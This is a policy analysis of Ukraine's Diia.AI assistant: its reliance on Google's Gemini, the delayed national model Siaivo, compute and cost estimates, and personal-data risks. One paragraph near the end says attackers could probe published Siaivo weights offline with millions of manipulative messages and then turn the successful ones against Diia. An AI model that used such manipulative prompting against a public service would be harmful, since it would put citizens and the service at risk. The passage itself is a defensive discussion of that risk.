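On the day the portal assistant opened, a quarter of all income certificates came from requests in the chat, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. The rest must have come through the ordinary service. Without Gemini, the people who used the chat would have had to use that service too, which takes a few more clicks.

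The portal's voice mode helps users who have poor eyesight, difficulty moving their hands or trouble reading small text, according to InternetUA's *Голосовий помічник у Дія.AI* (2026). The chat may be the only part of Diia they can use without help, so losing it would be more than an inconvenience. They also depend on a second foreign supplier, ElevenLabs, which provides the voice. If ElevenLabs cut off access, the text chat would continue, but it would not help these users.

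The ministry has not said what users would see if Gemini stopped responding. A simple fallback would be a search box with links to the most popular services. Even a short list would help most people, since a few services account for most requests in Diia. The ministry could also switch to a different model without rebuilding the services, because Diia describes them to Gemini through an open standard that works with other models. The team would still have to test the new model, and if it also came from an American company, a US order blocking Gemini might cover it too.

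### If the chat becomes the main entrance

The ministry wants people to rely on the assistant much more. In WIRED Greece's *Βαλέρια Κοβάλ* (2026), deputy minister Valeriia Koval described an "Agentic State" in which people can get a government service without understanding how the government works. Users now look for services, read the conditions and fill in forms themselves. If an AI agent does this for them for several years, many will no longer know which service they need or where to find it. An outage would then leave them helpless, even if every menu still worked.

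The menus might also get worse, because maintaining two ways to order each service costs money and the ministry may be tempted to offer new services only in the chat. Failures in proactive services would be less visible. If a widow expects Diia to tell her about a benefit and the part of the system that writes such messages fails, she may not notice that anything is missing. The ministry could design this service to work without a language model, using simple rules to find the people who qualify and send them a fixed message.

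Ukraine has had to replace a digital service in an emergency before. In the first days of the full-scale invasion, officials closed the state registers to protect the data, Koval said. This made digital passports unavailable in the app while police and soldiers were checking people's identity everywhere. Within days the ministry created eDocument, a temporary identity document showing the holder's passport details and tax number, which Koval said helped millions of people. The ministry could act quickly because it controlled the app and needed only a simple document. Replacing an assistant that handled hundreds of services would take much longer.

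The ministry can avoid most of this danger by also offering every service in the chat through a menu. It could also switch Gemini off for an hour at a quiet time, without warning the support staff, and see what people can still do. Such a test would cause little disruption while few people depend on the chat.

### Why Ukraine moved state data abroad

Relying on foreign clouds helped Ukraine survive the first months of the invasion. Before 2022, the state kept its most important data on servers inside the country. One of Russia's early missile strikes targeted a government data centre. By then, Ukrainian officials had begun copying data abroad, and parliament and the Cabinet changed the rules to allow it.

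Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices to Ukraine through Poland. Officials loaded them with data such as property and tax records, and Amazon copied the contents to its cloud. By the end of 2022, Amazon held more than 10 million gigabytes from Ukrainian ministries, universities and companies. Microsoft also moved government systems to its cloud, and both companies provided much of this help free. Russia could not destroy those copies without attacking a NATO country or breaking into the companies' clouds.

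Servers in Ukraine also need electricity, and Russia has attacked the power grid repeatedly since October 2022. On 23 November that year, missile strikes disconnected every nuclear power station under Ukrainian control from the grid and left most of the country without power. Data centres have batteries and diesel generators, but the generators need fuel and repairs, and AI processors use a great deal of electricity. A blackout also shuts down mobile masts, so people nearby may be unable to reach Diia wherever its model runs. With a foreign cloud, however, the assistant would keep working for people in other regions and for the millions of Ukrainians abroad.

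### Which risk is greater?

The experience of 2022 is a stronger argument for keeping data abroad than for relying on Gemini. If a missile destroyed the only copy of the property register, Ukraine might never fully recover it. A copy in a foreign cloud protects against that, and if the cloud company cut off access, the original would still be in Ukraine. The ministry has no copy of Gemini, but it would lose nothing irreplaceable if access ended, because another model could do the same job, though perhaps less well.

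Judged on availability alone, Gemini is also better than its reputation. The American measures of 2025 and 2026 lasted between one and three weeks, and neither affected Diia.AI, while attacks on Ukraine's power grid have continued for years. If the ministry moved the assistant to a single Ukrainian data centre, the service would probably be interrupted more often than it is now. However, the ministry would have more control over repairs, whereas nobody in Kyiv can shorten an American order.

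A dispute with Washington might coincide with a Russian offensive, when people most need help from the state and Ukrainian data centres are most likely to lose power. The safest arrangement is therefore two models that don't depend on the same company, government or power supply. The ministry's tests of a mixed system, with some AI work on its own servers and the rest in outside clouds, are a step towards this. But the mix protects the service only if each part can take over from the other. Otherwise, a failure of either the ministry's servers or Google will stop part of the assistant.

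## Can Ukraine replace Gemini with a model it controls?

Ukraine could probably already replace Gemini for most of what Diia.AI does. Some models that anyone can download handle Ukrainian well, and a few servers would be enough to run one for Diia's users. But the ministry has not announced a switch. It is waiting for its own models, none of which is ready. It has delayed the national model, Siaivo, from December 2025 to January 2027, and most of the computing capacity Ukraine wants for its own AI is still only planned.

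### How Kyivstar is building Siaivo

Siaivo ("radiance") is a version of Google's open-weight model Gemma that the mobile operator Kyivstar is adapting to Ukrainian. Under a June 2025 memorandum, Kyivstar develops the model, assembles the team and pays for the work. The ministry coordinates the experts and prepares the training data, according to Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (2026). Kyivstar will hand the finished model over to the state, and the project was using no state budget money at the start of 2026, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*.

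Gemma has already learned grammar, general knowledge and a good deal of Ukrainian from Google's training. Kyivstar's team trains it further on Ukrainian texts, then on examples of good answers, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. The ministry also considered models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and rejected Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025).

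Reports differ on which Gemma the team is using. The ministry chose Gemma 3 in December 2025. Google released Gemma 4 four months later, and by June the team had decided to use it for the main model, according to Ukrainian Wall's *Український ШІ «Сяйво» знову відкладають* (2026). In August, InternetUA still named Gemma 3. Both reports may be right, because the team first built a small trial model, probably on Gemma 3, to practise for the large main model.

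The trial model has 4 billion parameters. Andrii Zhelezniak, who manages the work at Kyivstar, told Економічна правда that the team built it to practise training, testing and evaluating answers before spending much more on a larger model. The team had also planned a medium-sized model but decided to skip it. The trial model went into closed testing in June 2026, according to Glavcom's *Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель* (2026). InternetUA gives the date as June 2025, which must be a mistake because the partners only signed their memorandum that month.

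#### The tokeniser

The tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If its developers built it mainly from English text, it may keep "certificate" whole but split the Ukrainian *dovidka* into several tokens. The model then needs more computing to read and write a sentence in Ukrainian than the same sentence in English, and has more chances to put a word together wrongly.

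Lapa is another Ukrainian model based on Gemma. To make its tokeniser more efficient, its developers replaced 80,000 of about 250,000 tokens with Ukrainian ones. Lviv Polytechnic, a university whose researchers worked on Lapa, says the model now needs a third fewer tokens for the same tasks. At that rate, a request of 8,000 tokens would shrink to about 5,300.

The saving requires the model to learn what the new tokens mean. The Siaivo team had already made a Ukrainian tokeniser when it chose Gemma 4, so it had to adapt the tokeniser again.

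#### The data

About 90 institutions are supplying texts, including state bodies, universities and media companies. The state archives alone have provided 10 terabytes, which Delo.ua's *Іспит на знання мови* (2026) equates to 70,000 books. That is more than 140 megabytes a book, but the plain text of a book takes up only about one megabyte, so most of the 10 terabytes must be scanned images. If the comparison with books is right, the archives' files contain about 70 gigabytes of text, less than 1% of the 10 terabytes.

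Software has to turn the scans into text, which people then have to correct. On 9 November 2026, the developers were still looking for volunteers to compare the recognised text with the original pages, mark handwriting and add missing lines, according to InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»*.

These texts should improve Siaivo's Ukrainian and its knowledge of the country's history. They will help Diia.AI less, because it needs current rules on certificates and benefits, which it already looks up before answering. Kyslyi told 24 Канал that the context a model receives is starting to matter more than the model. He said small open models such as Gemma 4 give decent answers "out of the box" and would give correct ones if connected to the right sources. This is a good argument for publishing more official data, but it weakens the case for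 making Diia.AI wait for Siaivo.

### A launch date that keeps moving

The planned release has slipped by 13 months since the memorandum.

| When | What officials or developers expected |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | A first version by December 2025 |
| January 2026 | A beta version in spring 2026 |
| March 2026 | An open test at the end of spring |
| June 2026 | Development finished by mid-November |
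| July 2026 | A release in the autumn |
| August 2026 | A test version by the end of December, open to the public in January 2027 |
| October 2026 | Public release in January 2027, together with the training data |

Minister Oksana Ferchuk gave the August dates in an interview, according to Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027*. She repeated the January date on 28 October, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry to build major AI data center* (2026).

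According to dev.ua, Borniakov blamed the delays on the need for a legal way to get consent to use texts, the difficulty of hiring IT specialists, and the choice of a base model, which took longer than planned. Kyivstar eased the staff shortage by bringing in people from its own team. Borniakov wanted a rule that would let the developers train on anything published openly on a website. He argued that the ministry could not ignore copyright because it would build state services on the model.

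January is a realistic date for the test version Ferchuk promised, since the team has rehearsed the process and doesn't need every scanned page before starting. The team would then need more time to connect the model to Diia's services and check its answers, so Diia.AI will probably still use Gemini for much of 2027.

### Will Siaivo run Diia.AI at all?

Danylo Tsvok, then the ministry's AI chief, said in RBC-Ukraine's *AI with Ukrainian DNA* that Diia.AI would be the first service to get the national model. Ferchuk seemed to suggest otherwise in August 2026, when she was asked whether people would use Siaivo through the app or a separate interface. She replied, "I don't think this will be tied to Diia."

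She may have meant only that the public test would have its own website. InternetUA's report from the same week still lists Diia.AI among the services that Siaivo will support. The ministry also has another candidate, the Diia AI LLM, a small model just for Diia that it announced in March 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* (2026). It planned to train this model on data about government services, using processors from the Polish company Beyond.pl. The partnership also covers a model to help judges draft decisions.

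Some articles, such as Root Nation's *Diia AI LLM*, confusingly use the name for the national model, Siaivo. Siaivo is meant to have a general knowledge of Ukrainian language, history and law, whereas the smaller model only has to be good at Diia's services, which makes it the more natural replacement for Gemini. However, the ministry said in March only that it was starting work on the smaller model, and it does not appear to have reported any progress since.

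### What is running and what is planned

Google is also helping to build Siaivo, the model that could replace Gemini. Kyivstar trains Siaivo on Google's computers outside Ukraine and will move the finished model to Ukrainian data centres, according to Reuters. Ukrainian Wall adds that the team had to rebuild part of its training process for Google's chips, because most of the industry uses Nvidia's.

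The ministry's first site for running AI is the AI Factory, a state computing facility with Nvidia technology. In March the ministry said the facility would open "later this year". By June the state had bought some of the equipment. In October, Ferchuk announced a much larger data centre in Ukraine, and the ministry wants to hold a tender for it among private investors.

Kyivstar has a similar plan with a different ministry, the Economy Ministry. They signed a memorandum in June, and Kyivstar's foreign parent company, VEON, promised financial backing. Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, told Lo Nostro and Marchandon (2026, *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar*) that a first phase could need at least 3 to 5 megawatts and tens of millions of dollars. He said the military was the biggest user of AI in Ukraine and could not run its computing abroad. The memorandum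 commits the parties only to exploring the possibility of an AI data centre, according to Економічна правда's *Київстар, VEON та Мінекономіки підписали Меморандум про наміри створення AI Data Center*. It is unclear whether the two ministries want one large data centre or two.

| Project | Latest known stage |
|---|---|
| Siaivo's 4-billion-parameter trial model | Closed testing since June 2026 |
| The full Siaivo | In development, with a test version due in December 2026 |
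| Diia AI LLM | Announced in March 2026 |
| AI Factory | Some equipment bought by June 2026, opening due in 2026 |
| The ministry's large data centre | Tender planned |
| Kyivstar's data centre | Memorandum signed |

Diia.AI doesn't need a large data centre. Usage in the app's first month suggested about 10 million messages a month, or an average of four a second. If traffic peaks at 20 messages a second and each takes 8,500 tokens to read and answer, the model has to process 170,000 tokens a second at peak. For each token, a model does roughly two calculations for every parameter it uses.

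One version of Gemma 4 has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion of them for any one token. It would need about 1.4 quadrillion calculations a second. An Nvidia B200, the type of processor at Beyond.pl, can do about 2.2 quadrillion at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so two would be enough by this estimate. Writing answers uses processors less efficiently than reading requests, which might double the number to four. These would fit in one standard server, which holds eight. A model that uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token would need about three servers.

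This is a rough estimate, and a missile attack could bring far more than 20 messages a second. Even so, Diia.AI alone would use only a small part of the AI Factory's capacity. The factory needs megawatts of power to serve the army and businesses and to train new models.

### Could a smaller model do the work?

Diia.AI launched on a fairly light model from early 2025, so a replacement doesn't have to match the best models of late 2026. It has to understand hurried Ukrainian, choose the right service from a short list, explain official texts without adding to them, and leave placeholders such as "Person 1" unchanged.

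The ministry has compared several open-weight models, including Gemma, Mistral's models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Kyslyi told Marchandon and Lo Nostro that Gemma and Mistral had matched remote-only models on many tests. He didn't say which tests or remote models he meant, or how GPT-OSS had done. The open models may have done worse on other tests.

In August 2026 the ministry's AI centre published a ranking of models by how well they work in Ukrainian. The tests cover translation, reading comprehension, school-leaving exams, logic and following complex instructions. InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026) names three leaders, and Ukraine could run any of them on its own machines:

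- **Gemma 4** with 26 billion parameters, as Google released it, which did especially well at logic and following instructions
- **MamayLM**, a series of Ukrainian models that the Bulgarian institute INSAIT built on Gemma 3
- **Lapa**, which had some of the best results in translation

Gemma 4's strength at following instructions is the most useful result for Diia.AI, because that is mainly what choosing a service and filling in its parameters requires. If the unmodified model already does this well, Kyivstar's months of work on Siaivo will have to improve on it noticeably.

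MamayLM shows that a Ukrainian model of a practical size is possible without a national programme. INSAIT reported that version 1.0, which runs on a single processor, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in chats on Ukrainian topics, and that version 2.0 comes in sizes of 12 and 27 billion parameters. Both claims come from the model's developers. The ranking is not fully independent either, because Yurii Paniv, who leads Lapa's development, helped write its rules. But the ministry has published the code and data, so anyone can repeat the tests.

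None of these tests shows whether a model can do Diia.AI's job. The ranking does not yet cover administrative procedures, official texts or the handling of personal data, although there are plans to add them. A school exam also contains no mixed Ukrainian and Russian. Borniakov told Reuters that people in his home town of Bolhrad mix Ukrainian, Russian and Bulgarian, and that existing models handle this mix poorly.

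The ministry could test a local model by sending it a copy of each cleaned request while users continue to see Gemini's answers. After a few weeks, it could count how often the two models chose different services and have people decide which was right. If the local model disagreed with Gemini on 2% of certificate requests and was wrong half the time, switching would introduce one new error per hundred certificate requests. The ministry could then judge whether more control was worth the added errors.

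#### What Estonia did without a large model

Estonia's Bürokratt, a network of chatbots on the websites of public bodies, shows that a state assistant can start with much simpler technology. Estonia began to introduce the chatbots in 2022. Its Information System Authority manages the software and publishes the code, so other governments can copy it.

Bürokratt originally matched each question to a topic officials had prepared and returned the answer they had written for it. It passed questions it couldn't match to a human official. A small program can do this on an ordinary server. It can't invent a rule, because it doesn't write its own answers, and it doesn't need to send citizens' words to a foreign model.

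The drawback of a matcher like Estonia's is that officials have to foresee the questions. "I need an income certificate" is easy to match, but a displaced person's question about a damaged house, a sick mother and a lost passport may fit five topics or none. Still, a few services account for most requests in Diia, so a matcher could handle many requests and would be a good emergency replacement if Gemini failed.

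### Would it be cheaper?

Tsvok said the national model would be 2.5 to 3 times cheaper than foreign ones. RBC-Ukraine doesn't report how he calculated this or which foreign models he meant. The national model can't currently be cheaper for the budget than Gemini, since Google gives Diia.AI its tokens for free.

If Ukraine had to pay for Gemini, a year of traffic at the app's first-month level would cost roughly $440,000 at Gemini 2.5 Flash prices. A server with eight B200 processors costs about half a million dollars, and Diia.AI would need two in case one failed. Spread over four years, the two would cost about $250,000 a year. Electricity, repairs and engineers would add to that and might cancel out any savings.

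If people used the assistant ten times as much, Gemini would cost about $4.4 million a year, because Google charges for every token. To run its own model, the ministry would need perhaps six servers, at about $750,000 a year. Tsvok's ratio would then be a conservative estimate, even with the cost of a good team of engineers included, and a Ukrainian tokeniser would widen the gap. His claim therefore makes sense for the state he hopes to build, in which AI agents handle most services, but not for the assistant at its current level of use.

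### Other ways to leave Google's cloud

Diia.AI uses Gemini remotely, but Google has also offered Gemini for customers' own data centres since August 2025, through a product called Google Distributed Cloud. One version works with no connection to Google or the internet and is meant for governments and armies. Singapore's GovTech was among the early customers Google named. Marchandon and Lo Nostro's description of Gemini as "remote-only" is therefore accurate for Diia.AI's use of it, but not for Gemini in general.

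There is no public sign that Google has offered Ukraine a locally installed Gemini or quoted a price for one. This option would meet Kyslyi's condition that Ukraine can run a model on its own machines, and it would take the least work because the team could keep much of what it has written and tested for Gemini. But Ukraine would still depend on Google for new versions, repairs and a valid contract, and Google would not publish the weights, so the ministry could not move the model to other machines. An American export order could also block delivery.

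An unmodified Gemma 4 or a ready-made MamayLM would give the ministry more freedom. The ministry could copy either model to as many servers as it liked, and nobody could switch those copies off from abroad.

The mixed system that the ministry was testing in May would send some requests to Gemini and handle the rest locally. Its value for privacy depends on how Diia divides the requests. The obvious rule is to process a request locally if the gateway finds personal details in it. This rule would not change the number of names that reach Google, because Diia would still send Google the requests in which the gateway missed a name.

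Dividing requests by subject would work better. Diia could keep every question about injuries, missing relatives, military service or shelling on its own servers, even if the gateway found no name in it. The safest rule would be to send a request to Gemini only when the local model failed.

| Arrangement | Where citizens' words go | Who could stop it from abroad | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
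| Gemini through Vertex AI | Google's cloud | Google or Washington, at once | In use |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | The state's machines | Google or Washington, gradually | For some customers, but unclear for Ukraine |
| Unmodified Gemma 4 or MamayLM | The state's machines | Nobody, once Ukraine has a copy | Yes, given a few servers |
| Siaivo or the Diia AI LLM | The state's machines | Nobody, once Ukraine has a copy | No |
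| A mix of local model and Gemini | Both | Google or Washington, in part | In testing in May 2026 |

### What would change for personal data?

If a model on the state's own servers answered every request, the ministry's promise that personal data does not reach Gemini would no longer depend on how well the gateway finds names. If the gateway missed the name "Danylo Kovalenko", the name would stay in the systems that already hold his residence record. Google would have nothing to keep or hand to American investigators. If the state enterprise Diia ran the servers, the ministry would also avoid the legal question of whether a foreign company may process personal data for it.

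A model Ukraine controls could also make the assistant more useful. If a user asked whether she had worked long enough for a pension, the model could read her insurance record and answer. The ministry can't let Gemini read that record without breaking its promise.

With its own model, the ministry would still have most of its other duties, such as telling people how long it keeps their chats and who reads them. It would also have a new reason to collect more data, since a model allowed to see registers could draw on a person's whole history. An intruder who broke into that system would find much more than one who read the cleaned requests. The ministry would also need a separate solution for voice as long as ElevenLabs provides it.

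Who ran the servers would also matter. If Kyivstar did, the legal question about private companies would come back. Kyivstar is also the mobile operator for millions of Diia users and can see when their phones contact Diia. If it held the requests as well, it would have both records needed to match a nameless request to a phone.

Siaivo adds a risk that Diia.AI does not have with Gemini. The ministry plans to publish the model, and the institutions contributing texts include court registries and archives. According to Ukrainian Wall, the team has had to build a system to remove personal data from this material. Software that removes names always misses some, so Siaivo might output a name that was left in, and the ministry could not remove it from copies of the model that people had already downloaded. The same would apply if the ministry trained the model on citizens' chats.

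Publishing the weights would also help attackers. They could run Siaivo on their own computers, try millions of manipulative messages without any filter detecting them, and then use the successful ones against Diia. Borniakov told Reuters, "We understand immediately after release it will be attacked." The ministry could reduce this risk by keeping the version in Diia private and publishing only the general one.

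### What Ukraine would still depend on

The licence terms depend on which version of Google's Gemma the team finally uses. Gemma 3 comes with Google's own terms, which forbid certain uses and let Google restrict use that breaks them. Developers must also pass the same limits on to anyone who gets an adapted version, so Siaivo could not be open source in the strict sense. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without such limits, which is a good reason for switching the base model. Ukraine would still rely on Google or another developer for the next generation. Economic and political pressure could make open models scarcer. In July 2026, for example, China's government considered curbs on its companies' best open models.

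The AI Factory uses processors designed by Nvidia, an American company, and the US government can put them under export controls. Processors that Ukraine already owns would keep working after a ban, so this dependence is much less urgent than dependence on a cloud account. A ban would matter when the processors broke or the ministry wanted more.

A single private company, Kyivstar, pays for Siaivo, trains it and employs most of the people who understand it. If Kyivstar lost interest or ran short of money, the ministry would need its own engineers, who are hard to hire. Hackers have also disabled Kyivstar's network in the past. The ministry would be safer if it received the training code and data along with the model, and if its own team could repeat the training.

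A local model needs power in a country whose grid Russia keeps attacking. Reuters reported that Kyivstar has installed more than 3,500 backup generators for its own operations. Diia.AI would need little power, because a server of the type at Beyond.pl draws at most about 14 kilowatts. Two of them with cooling would use about as much as a large shop, which one ordinary generator could supply.

An open-weight model would also let Ukraine keep a second copy outside the range of most Russian missiles. Estonia already stores copies of its most important registers in Luxembourg, on servers that Estonia controls. Ukraine could run one copy of its model in Kyiv and another in Poland on the same terms. If the power failed in Kyiv, Diia could send requests to the copy in Poland, and the ministry would not need Google's permission to use either.
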